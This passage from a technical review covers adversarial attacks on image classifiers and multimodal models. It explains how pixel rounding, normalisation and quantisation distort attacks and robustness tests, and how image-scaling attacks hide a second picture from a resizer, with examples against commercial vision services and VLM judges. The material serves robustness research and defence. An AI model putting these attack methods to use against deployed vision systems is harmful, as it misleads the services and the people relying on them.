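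Image size probably matters too, since Bu and colleagues trace the original remark to experiments on MNIST, whose images have only 784 values each. In one of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the average change needed to reach the easiest wrong class had an ℓ2 norm of 1.94, or about 18 levels per value. A change with the same norm would average just under one level if spread over the 268,203 values that Inception v3 takes. Rounding can therefore ruin an attack on a large image even if it would hardly affect one on a small image.

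### Why step size matters

Rounding does not change images made by the basic iterative method (BIM), because the method keeps every pixel value a whole number. At each step it raises or lowers each value by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes the model's answer worse. If that amount is one level, a red value of 200 can become 199 or 201 but not 200.4, so the image can be saved after any step without rounding.

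FGSM takes a single step, and its small rounding gap came from the size of that step. The default was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 76.5 levels. When Bu and colleagues changed it to 76/255, exactly 76 levels, the gap fell from 0.03 per cent to zero.

Most other tools have no such setting. Some add random noise or adjust the step size during the attack, and others use a general-purpose optimiser that can produce any real number. Bu and colleagues tried fixing the step size, allowing a larger overall change, and requiring higher confidence in the wrong answer. These remedies helped three tools, including C&W-L2, but made the changes larger or the attacks slower. For ten of the fourteen affected tools, adjusting the settings did not help.

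An attack with the right step size can still fail if its software adds a final search. Foolbox, a popular collection of attacks, includes a version of BIM that by default looks for a smaller change once it has succeeded. It searches along the straight line between the clean and attacked images, repeatedly halving the interval, to find the point nearest the clean image that still fools the model. Suppose BIM has moved one value from 120 to 123 and another from 80 to 79, and the search stops 30 per cent of the way out from the clean image. The values are then 120.9 and 79.7, which round to 121 and 80, so the first change shrinks to a third of its original size and the second vanishes. The search also leaves an image that only just fools the model, so a small rounding change can undo the attack. With the search switched on, the rounding gap for BIM rose from 0 to 90 per cent.

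Researchers usually judge an attack by how small its changes are, so the final search makes it look better. A comparison that ignores rounding can therefore favour the attack that is less useful in practice.

### Choosing which way to round

Rounding each value to the nearest level doesn't take the model's response into account, although the attacker often knows what it will be. Bonnet and colleagues use this knowledge to choose whether to round each value up or down. If the attack has produced 200.4, their method may store either 200 or 201. An image with n values has about 2^n combinations, too many to try, so they use optimisation to look for one that keeps the final change small and still fools the model.

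For each value, let u be the change that the attack made and q the further change from rounding. Let g be the gradient, which tells the attacker how fast the model's preference for the correct class rises as this value rises. The method picks the q that minimises

(u + q)² + λ·g·q

The first term is the squared size of the final change. The second estimates the effect on the model, and λ sets how much that effect counts. Each value has its own small calculation, so the computer can choose each one separately.

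When u = 0.4, rounding down removes the change and adds 0 to the first term, while rounding up leaves a change of 1 and adds 1. If g is positive, a lower value helps the attack, so rounding down both helps the attack and keeps the change small. If g is negative, rounding up helps the attack but makes the change larger, and the method rounds up only when λ times the size of g is at least 1. When λ is zero, the method always rounds towards the clean image. As λ grows, more values round in the direction that helps the attack.

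The method then searches for the smallest λ that works. It sorts the values by the λ at which they would switch direction, which puts those with the most effect for the least added change first. It switches the first half of the list and tests the resulting image on the real model. If the image fools the model, the method tries fewer switches, and otherwise it tries more. Repeatedly halving the list this way took at most 18 calls to the model per ImageNet picture, which is little computation compared with the attack itself.

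Bonnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs, measuring the size of each change as its root mean square in levels. The table gives their four examples, which they made with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common iterative attack. The robust model is an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The examples are among the worst cases, in which the change that fools this model is visible.

| Correct label and wrong label | Ordinary model, nearest level | Ordinary model, chosen direction | Robust model, nearest level | Robust model, chosen direction |
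|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign, doormat | 0.23 (fails) | 0.32 | 7.16 (fails) | 6.91 |
| Baseball, golf ball | 0.31 (fails) | 0.51 | 9.84 (fails) | 9.68 |
| Zebra, spiral | 0.33 (fails) | 0.42 | 9.09 (works) | 8.79 |
| School bus, trolley | 0.33 (fails) | 0.45 | 12.06 (fails) | 11.82 |

All eight images with chosen rounding directions fooled their model. On the ordinary model, the changes were slightly larger than those left by rounding to the nearest level, but still tiny. A root mean square change of 0.32 means that at most a tenth of the values differ from the clean image.

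The results on the robust model are more surprising because they show that a large budget alone doesn't guarantee that an attack survives rounding. Changes of 7 to 12 levels are far above half a level, yet rounding to the nearest level spoiled three of the four attacks, while rounding in chosen directions succeeded with smaller changes. The attacks probably failed because they again lacked a margin. They had looked for the smallest change that worked, so even a relatively small disturbance could undo the attack.

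Across the whole set, the method almost preserved the unrounded attacks' success rates at each size of change. Against a small ResNet, it slightly weakened the stronger attacks but improved FGSM, raising its success rate by 10 percentage points at a change of 0.4 of a level. The method can improve a weak attack because it computes a new gradient at the attacked image, so choosing the rounding directions works like an extra attack step.

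*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) extends this idea beyond the two nearest whole numbers and minimises how easily a detector could notice the change, instead of its size. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) also applies the method to JPEG files, where the numbers to be rounded are the strengths of wave patterns. It concludes that the method adds no extra distortion and that having to produce a real image is "not a hard constraint" for an attacker.

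All this requires the model's gradients. An attacker without them can search among whole-number images from the start, as Bu and colleagues do in their black-box attack. The attack draws random whole-number changes within the budget, keeps those that move the model's reported probabilities furthest in the desired direction, and narrows the range for some of the values before drawing again. In one example, with changes of up to 20 levels, Inception v3 classified a photograph of a flamingo as a "hook" after 388 rounds. The attack succeeded on close to 100 per cent of images.

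An attacker can also compute the gradients on a different model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, studied such transfer attacks and compared ways of converting the results to integers, using ten models and fourteen attacks. Using the gradient to choose each integer preserved more of the attacks' success than rounding to the nearest level, always rounding up or dropping the fraction. If a pixel's original value is 200, dropping the fraction turns 200.4 back into 200 but 199.6 into 199, so small increases vanish while small decreases grow to a full level.

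### Recent attacks on saved images

Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 attack papers from major computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that the attacks in 88 per cent of them produced arrays of real numbers instead of images. They remarked that a defence could have stopped most of these attacks by checking whether the pixel values were whole numbers. More recent work often includes the step of saving the result as an image.

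One approach is to make the attack tolerate small errors. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that saving and reloading an adversarial image could remove its effect on a multimodal model. Its method therefore adds random noise about the size of the rounding error while computing the attack.

Another approach is to include the rounding in the attack. This is difficult because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a tiny change to a pixel value of 200.2 doesn't alter the rounded value. The gradient through a rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for altering personal photographs so that others cannot easily use them to train a deepfake generator, avoids this problem with the straight-through estimator. It rounds normally when computing the image but treats the rounding step as if it did nothing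 when computing the gradient. The optimiser can then move the change into the coarser patterns that JPEG compression preserves.

Attacks tested on saved files can be very effective. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four multimodal models with changes of up to 8 levels. They aimed to make each model's confidence low for correct answers and high for wrong ones, without changing the answers. They saved each attacked image with 8 bits per value, ran the model on it again and rejected the image if any word of the answer had changed.

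The measure of the effect is the probability that a correct answer receives more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. On clean images, the typical value was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and questions. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, it fell to 0.09 or less in all twelve combinations of model and question set. These figures include any loss from rounding.

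### Counterexamples that no file can hold

Rounding also matters to people who try to prove a model is safe. A formal verifier is a program that takes a model, an image and a perturbation budget and tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. If it finds a change that does, it returns that change as a counterexample. Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof or a counterexample.

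Most verifiers treat pixel values as real numbers. Suppose a model's answer changes only when a certain red value lies between 200.3 and 200.6. A verifier may correctly report a counterexample at 200.45, but an ordinary image file stores only whole values, and neither 200 nor 201 changes the answer. Bu and colleagues point out that verifiers described as complete are complete only for the model on its own. For a classifier that receives ordinary image files, they may return false alarms and fail to prove that a safe image is safe.

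MIPVerify, one of the verifiers Bu and colleagues ran, found counterexamples for 42 of the 100 MNIST digits in its demonstration, and none of them worked after rounding. This doesn't prove that the 42 digits were safe, because another whole-number image within the budget might still have fooled the model. To settle the matter, a verifier would have to consider the whole-number images themselves. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) takes a step in this direction with DLV, a tool that searches through discrete changes because images consist of 8-bit values. All of DLV's counterexamples survived rounding in the tests by Bu and colleagues, though these tests used only 20 images.

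A proof of safety carries over to whole pixel values more easily than a counterexample does. If no real-valued change within the budget fools the model, no whole-number change within it does either, since every whole number is a real number.

Whether a counterexample is a false alarm also depends on the rest of the pipeline. If the software does not round after resizing, an average of four pixels can reach the model as a fraction. For example, two pixels at 200 and two at 201 average 200.5, which is inside the dangerous range in the example. Only the original photograph is then limited to whole numbers, so an attacker with many pixels to adjust can produce values in the resized image that a 224 × 224 file could not store.

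A proof of safety has a separate weakness, because the computer that runs the model also rounds the numbers inside it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Such networks could mislead every verifier they tested. A verifier may therefore prove a model safe in exact arithmetic even though the deployed version gives a different answer on the same whole-number image.

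## How do normalisation and integer input formats distort attacks and tests?

Most attack code changes the array that enters the model, not the picture in the file. Depending on the model, the array's values may run from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1 or over some other range, so the same numerical change can alter the picture by very different amounts. A tester who overlooks this may run an attack several times weaker than intended and conclude that the model is robust. On chips with integer inputs, converting the values to integers can also merge neighbouring brightness levels or cut off the brightest and darkest ones.

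### Four conventions

There is no standard way to normalise an image, and Bu and colleagues list several formulas for models trained on ImageNet. For Inception v3, the code of ZOO, a black-box attack, converts a pixel level i to i/255 − 0.5, while the Keras library converts it to 2i/255 − 1. Keras's versions of VGG and ResNet subtract the average level of the training images without rescaling. Other versions of ResNet also divide by the standard deviation, as PyTorch's recipe does.

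The table applies each formula to the red channel, whose average level in PyTorch's recipe is 123.7. The last column shows the most the picture can change if a tester applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values.

| Formula | Range for red | Red 200 becomes | One level becomes | Levels allowed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i/255 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.284 | 0.0039 | 8 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.569 | 0.0078 | 4 |
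| i − mean | −123.7 to 131.3 | 76.3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| (i/255 − mean) / deviation | −2.12 to 2.25 | 1.307 | 0.0171 | 1.8 |

The array doesn't record which formula produced it, so if an app uses the wrong one, the model processes each value as if it came from the formula used in training. The next table converts the results back into levels to show the picture the model effectively receives.

| Model expects | App supplies | Level 0 becomes | Red 200 becomes | Red 255 becomes |
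|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2i/255 − 1 | i/255 − 0.5 | 64 | 164 | 191 |
| i/255 − 0.5 | 2i/255 − 1 | −128 | 273 | 383 |
| mean and deviation | 2i/255 − 1 | 65 | 157 | 182 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | mean and deviation | −143 | 294 | 414 |
| i − mean | 2i/255 − 1 | 123 | 124 | 125 |

Some of these mistakes halve the contrast, and others produce levels that no picture can contain. In the last row, the whole picture shrinks to about two levels of grey, so the model receives a nearly blank image.

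The damage also depends on the task. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, wrong ranges and swapped colours lowered the mean average precision of object detectors by at most 4 points, but lowered the accuracy of classifiers far more.

Developers can also normalise images twice. In *Normalization of Floats in TFLite*, a thread on the forum of the camera maker OpenMV, a user describes following a Keras tutorial that builds preprocessing into the model, then normalising the images again when running it. If both steps apply 2i/255 − 1 to each value i, a red value of 200 becomes 0.569 after the first step and −0.996 after the second, equivalent to an original value of about 0.6 out of 255. Every other pixel also ends up within one level of black.

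### A budget in the wrong unit

Suppose a tester wants to allow changes of 8 levels and sets ε to 8/255, or 0.0314. This is correct if the attack works on pixel values from 0 to 1. If it works on values that PyTorch's recipe has already normalised, the limit for red is only

0.0314 × 0.229 × 255 = 1.83 levels

The limits for green and blue are 1.79 and 1.80 levels. To allow 8 levels, the tester would have to set ε to 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue. Saving the image in whole levels reduces the largest possible change from about 1.8 levels to 1, an eighth of what the tester intended.

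The model then looks more robust than it is. The opposite mistake is to convert the budget to 0.137 when the model's own code does the normalising. The attack can then change red by up to 35 levels, which makes the model look more fragile than it is.

How much this matters depends on the model. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) tests networks that look at images drawn from market data and predict whether the price will rise or fall the next day. It scores them from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right), and states its budgets in pixel levels. One small network scored 0.089 without an attack, −0.014 when PGD could change each value by a quarter of a level, and −0.317 when it could change each by a full level. A tester who meant to allow one level but actually allowed a quarter would have reported that the attack reduced this network to guessing,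 when it could make the network wrong more often than right. For a ResNet in the same tests, the mistake would hardly have mattered, since a quarter of a level already brought its score to −0.999. (Changes that small would vanish in a saved file, so these are tests of the array.)

Common sanity checks can miss an attack budget set in the wrong unit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for robustness tests, recommends verifying that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows, and that a very large budget reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. A budget of 1 should allow any picture, but if it is applied after PyTorch's normalisation, it lets red values change by only 58 of 255 levels. That is probably still enough to fool an undefended model every time, so the attack could pass both checks.

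*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter check, which modifies the model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example and then counts how often the attack finds one. One published attack succeeded on only 4 per cent of the images, and its evaluation code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. The check should also expose a unit error, provided the tester uses the intended number of levels to place the known adversarial example. If the example and the attack share the wrong unit, the attack can still pass.

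Any small coding error can hide a weakness in a defence. Sabre's original evaluation, published in 2024, reported that attacks succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) changed one line of Sabre's code, and the success rate rose to 100 per cent. One warning sign in the original results was that the model was more accurate under attack than without one.

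Results at a single budget are also hard to correct afterwards. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of images the model still classifies correctly as the budget grows. If the budget is in the wrong unit, readers can rescale the curve's axis. After PyTorch's normalisation, for example, the result for 8 levels lies at a nominal budget of about 35/255.

### Clipping in the wrong space

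Attack code also has to keep each value within the limits of a real picture. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, it sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Applying the same limits to normalised values damages the picture. A normalised red value of 0 stands for level 124 and a value of 1 for level 182, so any darker red becomes 124 and any brighter red becomes 182. The example pixel, with red 200, green 120 and blue 80, becomes (182, 120, 104).

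The effect on the test depends on whether the code clips before or after it enforces the attack budget. If it clips last, the clipped colours cause mistakes even without an attack, and the model looks more fragile than it is. If it clips first and then enforces a budget of 0.031, a red value of 200 goes from 1.307 to 1 and back up to 1.276, the nearest value within the budget. Bright reds then always end up as dark as the budget allows, and dark reds as light as it allows, regardless of the gradient. The attack controls only the reds in between, so the model probably looks more robust than it is.

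Skipping the clipping isn't safe either, because adding 8 to the maximum red value of 255 gives 263, which an ordinary image file can't store.

Even correct clipping can make a change smaller. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) addresses this for random noise, which testers use as a simple attack. Suppose the noise adds 10 levels to a value of 250 and 10 to a value of 128. Its ℓ2 norm is 14.1 levels, but clipping at 255 reduces the changes to 5 and 10, with a norm of 11.2. The method calculates how much to enlarge the noise before clipping, which here is 32 per cent. After clipping, the changes are 5 and 13.2, and the norm is 14.1 again.

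### Which levels merge in an integer input

For a range from −1 to 1 and a scale of s = 2/255, one integer step equals exactly one level, so each of the 256 levels can keep its own code. Whether it does depends on the rounding rule, because every level falls halfway between two integers. Red 200, for example, gives 0.5686 / (2/255) = 72.5. Always rounding halves up keeps all the levels distinct. Python's *round* function rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so levels 199 and 200, at 71.5 and 72.5, both become 72. In exact arithmetic this would leave only 129 codes in use, but in practice tiny floating-point errors break the ties in ways that are hard to predict.

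Some software avoids these fractions. According to *Normalization of images, access to output*, another OpenMV thread, the company's code divides by 255 only if the model takes floating-point input. It just shifts the levels down for int8 models and passes them on unchanged for models that take unsigned 8-bit integers (uint8, from 0 to 255).

Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* allows this shortcut for uint8 models when pixel values run from 0 to 255, but says that developers should in general apply the model's own parameters. Its MobileNet example has a mean and standard deviation of 127.5, a scale of 1/128 and a zero point of 128. With these parameters, a red value of 200 becomes 200.8, which rounds to 201, so the shortcut is off by one. A value of 255 becomes 256, which does not fit into 8 bits. Code that clips will return 255, the same result as for 254, but code that only casts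 to an 8-bit type may wrap round to 0 and turn white into black.

The shortcut causes larger errors with PyTorch's constants. The correct int8 code for red 200 is 56, but subtracting 128 gives 72, which represents red 217. The example pixel becomes (217, 123, 67), a more vivid orange.

Even correct conversion merges some levels here, because the 256 levels in each channel map to only 236 codes for red, 240 for green and 239 for blue. As a result, 20 of the 255 possible one-level increases in red have no effect. For example, red levels 194 and 195 share a code, while 193 has a different one.

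Rounding inputs to integer codes is a weak defence. Across the three colours, about 7 per cent of one-level pixel changes vanish, while the others grow slightly because one integer step equals, in red, 1.09 levels. An attacker who knows the scale and zero point can avoid the changes that vanish. A change of 8 red levels always moves the integer code by 7 or 8.

### When the range is too narrow

A badly chosen range does more damage. Qiu and colleagues describe two ways the sample images can cause the converter to set a bad range. One extreme value stretches the range and makes the steps too coarse for ordinary values, while too few samples can make the range so narrow that ordinary values fall outside it.

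Suppose the converter's sample photographs are all dim, with no level above 180. Every level from 180 upwards then receives the top code, which is called saturation. If an attack raises a level from 176 to 184, only half of the change reaches the model, and raising or lowering a level of 220 by 8 has no effect. An attack computed on the floating-point version of the model would rely on all these changes. The developer may not notice the fault if the test photographs are as dim as the samples.

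A mistake in normalisation can also make the quantisation range wrong. Ameba's *Inputmeta File Modification*, a guide for chips that analyse video, has developers enter the mean and scale in a settings file before quantisation, and tells them to update both if they retrain the model on other data. If a developer leaves out the normalisation at this stage, the converter receives sample values from 0 to 255 and sets the quantisation scale to 1. When the finished app then supplies values from −1 to 1, all pixel levels up to 191 get one integer code and all higher levels get another.

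### Putting the normaliser inside the test

A tester can avoid most of these errors by treating the normaliser as the first layer of the model under test. The attack then changes pixel values on the file's 0–255 scale, clips them to that range, and measures its perturbation budget in the same units. The software computes the gradient through the normaliser, so the tester doesn't have to convert anything by hand.

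This arrangement is essential if the normaliser calculates a new mean and standard deviation for each input. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies such a case with signals instead of images. Normalisation gives every signal a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attack adds 0.1 to all the normalised values, the mean becomes 0.1, which no real signal could produce, and normalising again removes the change. The paper therefore alters the original signal and computes gradients through the normalisation. It also sets a separate perturbation limit for each channel, because a shared limit would disturb a channel that varies little far more than one that varies a lot.

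The tester should then save the attacked image, load it again and measure the change in levels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for 120,000 attacked images. None exceeded the budget of 8 levels, but 6.1 per cent were identical to the clean image. In most of those cases, rounding had removed the change that the attack had found.

### Copies of the processor

Attackers can't compute gradients through some preprocessing code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, met this problem with Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight multimodal model. They wrote a differentiable copy of its preprocessing, which resizes the image, normalises it and arranges it into patches. The attack used the copy to look for changes of up to 4 levels, and the team then measured the model's accuracy with the original processor.

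On MMVP, a set of questions about images, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 72.67 to 10.89 per cent. When each pixel value was instead moved up or down by 4 levels at random, the model kept about 92 per cent of its correct answers on average. An error in the copy of the processor can't have caused the drop under attack, because the scores come from the original processor. Such an error could only have made the search less effective, so an exact copy might have lowered accuracy further.

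Khanmohammadi and colleagues show how much an inexact copy of a model's processor can weaken an attack. In one experiment, one model judged whether another's answers were correct, and the attack tried to mislead the judge. Their copies matched the official processors exactly for three model families. Against judges from these families, the attack cut the average probability that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one from 0.688 to 0.223. Their copy for the fourth family, Molmo, was off by only about 0.004 on average but by up to 0.144 in places. When Molmo judged the answers of a model called Gemma, the attack lowered this probability only from 0.754 to 0.744.

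An attack that used no gradients and only queried Molmo's confidence score reduced the same figure to 0.611. When an attack with less access to the model does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Researchers usually suspect gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's failure to their copy. The evidence comes from one pair of models, because Molmo's confidence in the other two pairs it judged was no better than guessing even before the attack.

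Small differences are easy to introduce when copying a resizer. *Certified Interface Aliases* notes that the resizers it examined store their weights as integers, so a copy that uses floating-point weights may round some results differently. The paper checks that two outputs are identical by comparing digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the whole output, including its shape and number format. A digest can't show how far apart two outputs are, so a tester whose copy is not exact also needs to report the largest difference.

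### Black-box tools that use the target's normaliser

Some tools described as black-box rely on knowledge that a real attacker may lack. Bu and colleagues found that ZOO, AutoZOOM, GenAttack and SafeCV call the target system's normaliser, and therefore reclassified them as grey-box. These tools search among normalised values, so they need the right formula to turn the result back into a picture. If the target uses i/255 − 0.5 and the attacker assumes 2i/255 − 1, a normalised red value of 0.284 becomes 164 instead of 200.

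In 2019, Bu and colleagues knew of no method for inferring a system's normaliser, though later researchers have recovered other preprocessing settings by sending queries. An attacker doesn't need to know the normaliser if they search among images with integer pixel values from the start, as Bu and colleagues' attack does. Each query is then an ordinary image, which the target normalises itself.

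## How can resizing show the model a different picture?

Some resizers shrink a photograph by using a few of its pixels and ignoring the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels the resizer uses can change only those to the values of a second picture. A person who opens the file then sees the photograph, while the model receives the second picture. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

### Two pictures in one file

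Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 1024 × 1024 pixels to 224 × 224. The original has about 21 times as many pixels as the result. Nearest-neighbour resizing therefore uses about 1 in every 21 of the original pixels, and bilinear resizing without smoothing uses about 4. The rest have no effect on what the model receives.

A single row of numbers is enough to show the trick. Twelve pixels of bright sky, all at level 200, shrink to three by plain bilinear resizing. Each new pixel falls in the middle of a group of four old ones and takes the average of the two nearest. An attacker who wants the model to receive 50, 200, 50 darkens four of the twelve:

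200 **50 50** 200 | 200 200 200 200 | 200 **50 50** 200

The resizer doesn't use the outer pixels of each group, so it returns exactly 50, 200, 50. In a whole picture the same happens along the columns, so the attacker has to change at most 4 of every 16 pixels.

The change is harder to see in a larger photograph. From a distance, the eye roughly averages neighbouring pixels. In the 1024-pixel picture, a hidden patch at level 50 makes a sky at level 200 look about 29 levels darker if the resizer is bilinear, and 7 levels darker if it is nearest-neighbour. In a photograph 2240 pixels a side, bilinear resizing reads only 4 pixels in 100, so the sky looks 6 levels darker.

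The underlying effect is aliasing. Shrinking a row of pixels by a factor of four leaves one sample for every four original pixels, and the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each repeat of a pattern. A pattern that repeats more often than every eight original pixels is therefore too fine for the smaller picture. Unless the resizer smooths it away first, the pattern appears as a coarser one that was not in the original, like the false bands that appear on a striped shirt. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker chooses the fine pattern so that the coarser one forms a picture.

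### Computing the attack

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the photograph, y the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, and M the matrix of resizing weights. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂², subject to ‖M(x + δ) − y‖∞ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 255

The first condition keeps every value of the resized picture within τ levels of the hidden one, and the second makes sure that a file can store the result. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 1 per cent of the scale, or 2.55 levels. (Without these limits, linear algebra gives a direct solution through the pseudo-inverse of M.)

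For a 1024 × 1024 picture, δ has about a million unknowns per colour, and solving for them all at once is slow. The libraries that Xiao and colleagues examined shrink a picture in one direction and then in the other, so the attack can undo the two steps separately. It first computes a picture 224 pixels wide and 1024 high that becomes y when shrunk vertically. Then it computes a full-size picture that becomes this intermediate picture when shrunk horizontally. Each column in the first step and each row in the second is a separate problem with 1,024 unknowns.

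The attacker also needs the weights in M. These follow from the library's source code, but it is easier to resize a black picture with a white diagonal and read the weights off the result, as Xiao and colleagues did.

### Tests on commercial services

A company that runs a vision service does not publish its resizing method or the size of its model's input, but there are few plausible combinations of the two. Xiao and colleagues considered 100 input sizes, from 201 to 300 pixels a side, and three methods in each of two libraries, which makes 600 combinations. They prepared white pictures that each hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in separate regions, with each animal set to appear under a different combination. If the service returned the label "zebra", they knew which combination it used. Because each picture tested four combinations, 150 pictures covered them all.

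They applied this to services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. From the probes, they inferred that Azure, Aliyun and Tencent used OpenCV's bilinear resizing and that Baidu used its bicubic resizing, with inputs between 224 and 256 pixels a side. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs, none of which showed a sheep or a similar animal. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident answer for all 935. Azure returned several kinds of description, and its tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60 per cent of the photographs.

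This experiment measured the services' answers, not whether a person would notice the sheep. The photographs were only 800 × 600 pixels, so the services shrank them by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6 in each direction. At those sizes, bilinear resizing to 224 × 224 reads about 42 per cent of the pixels, so the hidden sheep may have been visible in many of the photographs. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some pairs of pictures work badly, such as a black picture hidden in a white one, which leaves visible dots.

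Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and said that they were fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

### Which resizers are vulnerable

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out what makes a resizer vulnerable. To compute a new pixel, a resizer places a window of weights, called a kernel, over the old pixels. The next new pixel uses the same window, moved along by the scaling ratio β, which is the old width divided by the new one. If the kernel's width σ is smaller than β, the window jumps over some pixels without reading them. In a picture that shrinks equally in both directions, the share of pixels that the resizer reads is at most

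σ² / β²

The attacker controls β by choosing the photograph's size, while the library sets σ. The table gives the kernel widths that the team found in three libraries' source code. It also gives the share of pixels that a fixed kernel reads when a picture shrinks from 1024 to 224 pixels a side (β = 4.57).

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 | Share read with a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
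| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β | 19% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β | 77% |
| Area averaging | β | β | β | – |

The figure for bicubic resizing overstates its safety, because the method gives most of the weight to the pixels nearest the centre of the window, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

The machine-learning frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow both used bilinear resizing by default. Caffe used OpenCV for this and TensorFlow used its own code, and both were vulnerable. PyTorch's image tools also used bilinear resizing by default, but they called Pillow, which protected them. PyTorch's own function for resizing arrays used the narrow filter by default. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) notes that a faster replacement for PyTorch's image tools used OpenCV, which brought the vulnerability back. Library defaults change, so developers need to check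 the version they use.

An attacker can choose a picture size that makes a resizer easier to attack. OpenCV centres its window for new pixel p (counting from 0) at position (p + 0.5)β − 0.5. When a picture of 1120 pixels shrinks to 224, β is 5 and the windows are centred at 2, 7, 12 and so on, exactly on old pixels. The neighbouring pixels then have zero bilinear weight, so the resizer uses 1 of every 25 pixels instead of 4. Quiring and colleagues found that this happens in OpenCV whenever β is an odd whole number, and in TensorFlow's default resizer whenever β is any whole number.

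### Why area averaging and wide kernels resist

Area averaging gives every old pixel the same weight. Applied to the attacked row of sky, it returns 125, 200, 125 instead of 50, 200, 50. Pillow's widened bilinear kernel returns 125, 191, 125. In a real picture the attack changes a smaller share of the pixels, only 4 in 16, so area averaging would return 163 for a dark patch. To bring the average of a group down from 200 to 50, an attacker must overwrite most of its pixels, which makes the hidden picture visible.

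Quiring and colleagues tested this with 600 photographs and the classifier VGG19. Their attacks could make nearly every resizer output the hidden picture, including Pillow's, so they showed attack images to 36 people to test whether the hidden picture was visible in the file. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing, they always saw them.

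The team then designed attacks for the robust resizers. Against Pillow, they let the attack change two pixels per window freely and the others by at most 10 levels. It failed on all 120 pairs of pictures with bilinear resizing and succeeded on only one with bicubic, but the hidden picture was plainly visible in that case. Against area averaging, they tried two attacks, one that spread the change over all the pixels in a group and one that pushed as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both made the hidden picture appear after resizing every time, but they typically changed the photograph by 95 and 118 levels respectively, which largely overwrote it. Choosing a photograph that already resembled the hidden picture did not help enough.

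Smoothing can reduce a model's accuracy and slow down resizing. Lohn ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through TensorFlow's resizer with and without antialiasing, TensorFlow's name for the widened kernel. On clean photographs, antialiasing lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 from 86.9 to 85.0 per cent and of VGG16 from 71.3 to 69.0 per cent. Lohn attributes the loss to blurring, but part of it may come from the mismatch with the resizer used in training, which retraining could remove. Lohn also found that antialiasing could be orders of magnitude slower on large images.

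### A correct answer about the wrong picture

An adversarial example exploits a mistake in the model, which labels the array it receives "doormat" even though a person would still see a street sign. In an image-scaling attack, the model correctly labels the image it receives after resizing, such as a picture of a sheep.

Lohn hid each of 1,000 photographs inside a different photograph of 2000 × 2000 pixels, placing it in the pixels that TensorFlow's bilinear resizer would read when shrinking the image to 299 × 299. Inception v3 then recognised 86.6 per cent of the hidden photographs, compared with 86.9 per cent when the same photographs were not hidden. It recognised only 0.2 per cent of the large photographs, no better than chance. A more accurate model would have recognised more of the hidden photographs, and a model immune to adversarial examples would have been fooled just as often.

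The attack targets the preprocessing, so it works on any model with the same resizer and input size, and the attacker doesn't need to know the weights. It fails when the input size is different. VGG16, whose input is 224 × 224, recognised none of the pictures hidden for Inception v3. Its accuracy on the large photographs still fell from 71.3 to 34.3 per cent, because scattered pixels of the hidden pictures got into its input. An attacker can also prepare for two sizes at once. Lohn made a file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 × 299 and a boat at 224 × 224.

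Image-scaling attacks change a few pixels by a very large amount, so the usual perturbation budgets rule them out. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) proves that if a resizer has no negative weights, as with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resizing, no pixel of the small picture can change by more than the largest change in the photograph. With a limit of 8 levels per pixel, a sky with a pixel value of 200 can reach the model at 192 but not at 50. A robustness test with this limit will therefore never find an image-scaling attack.

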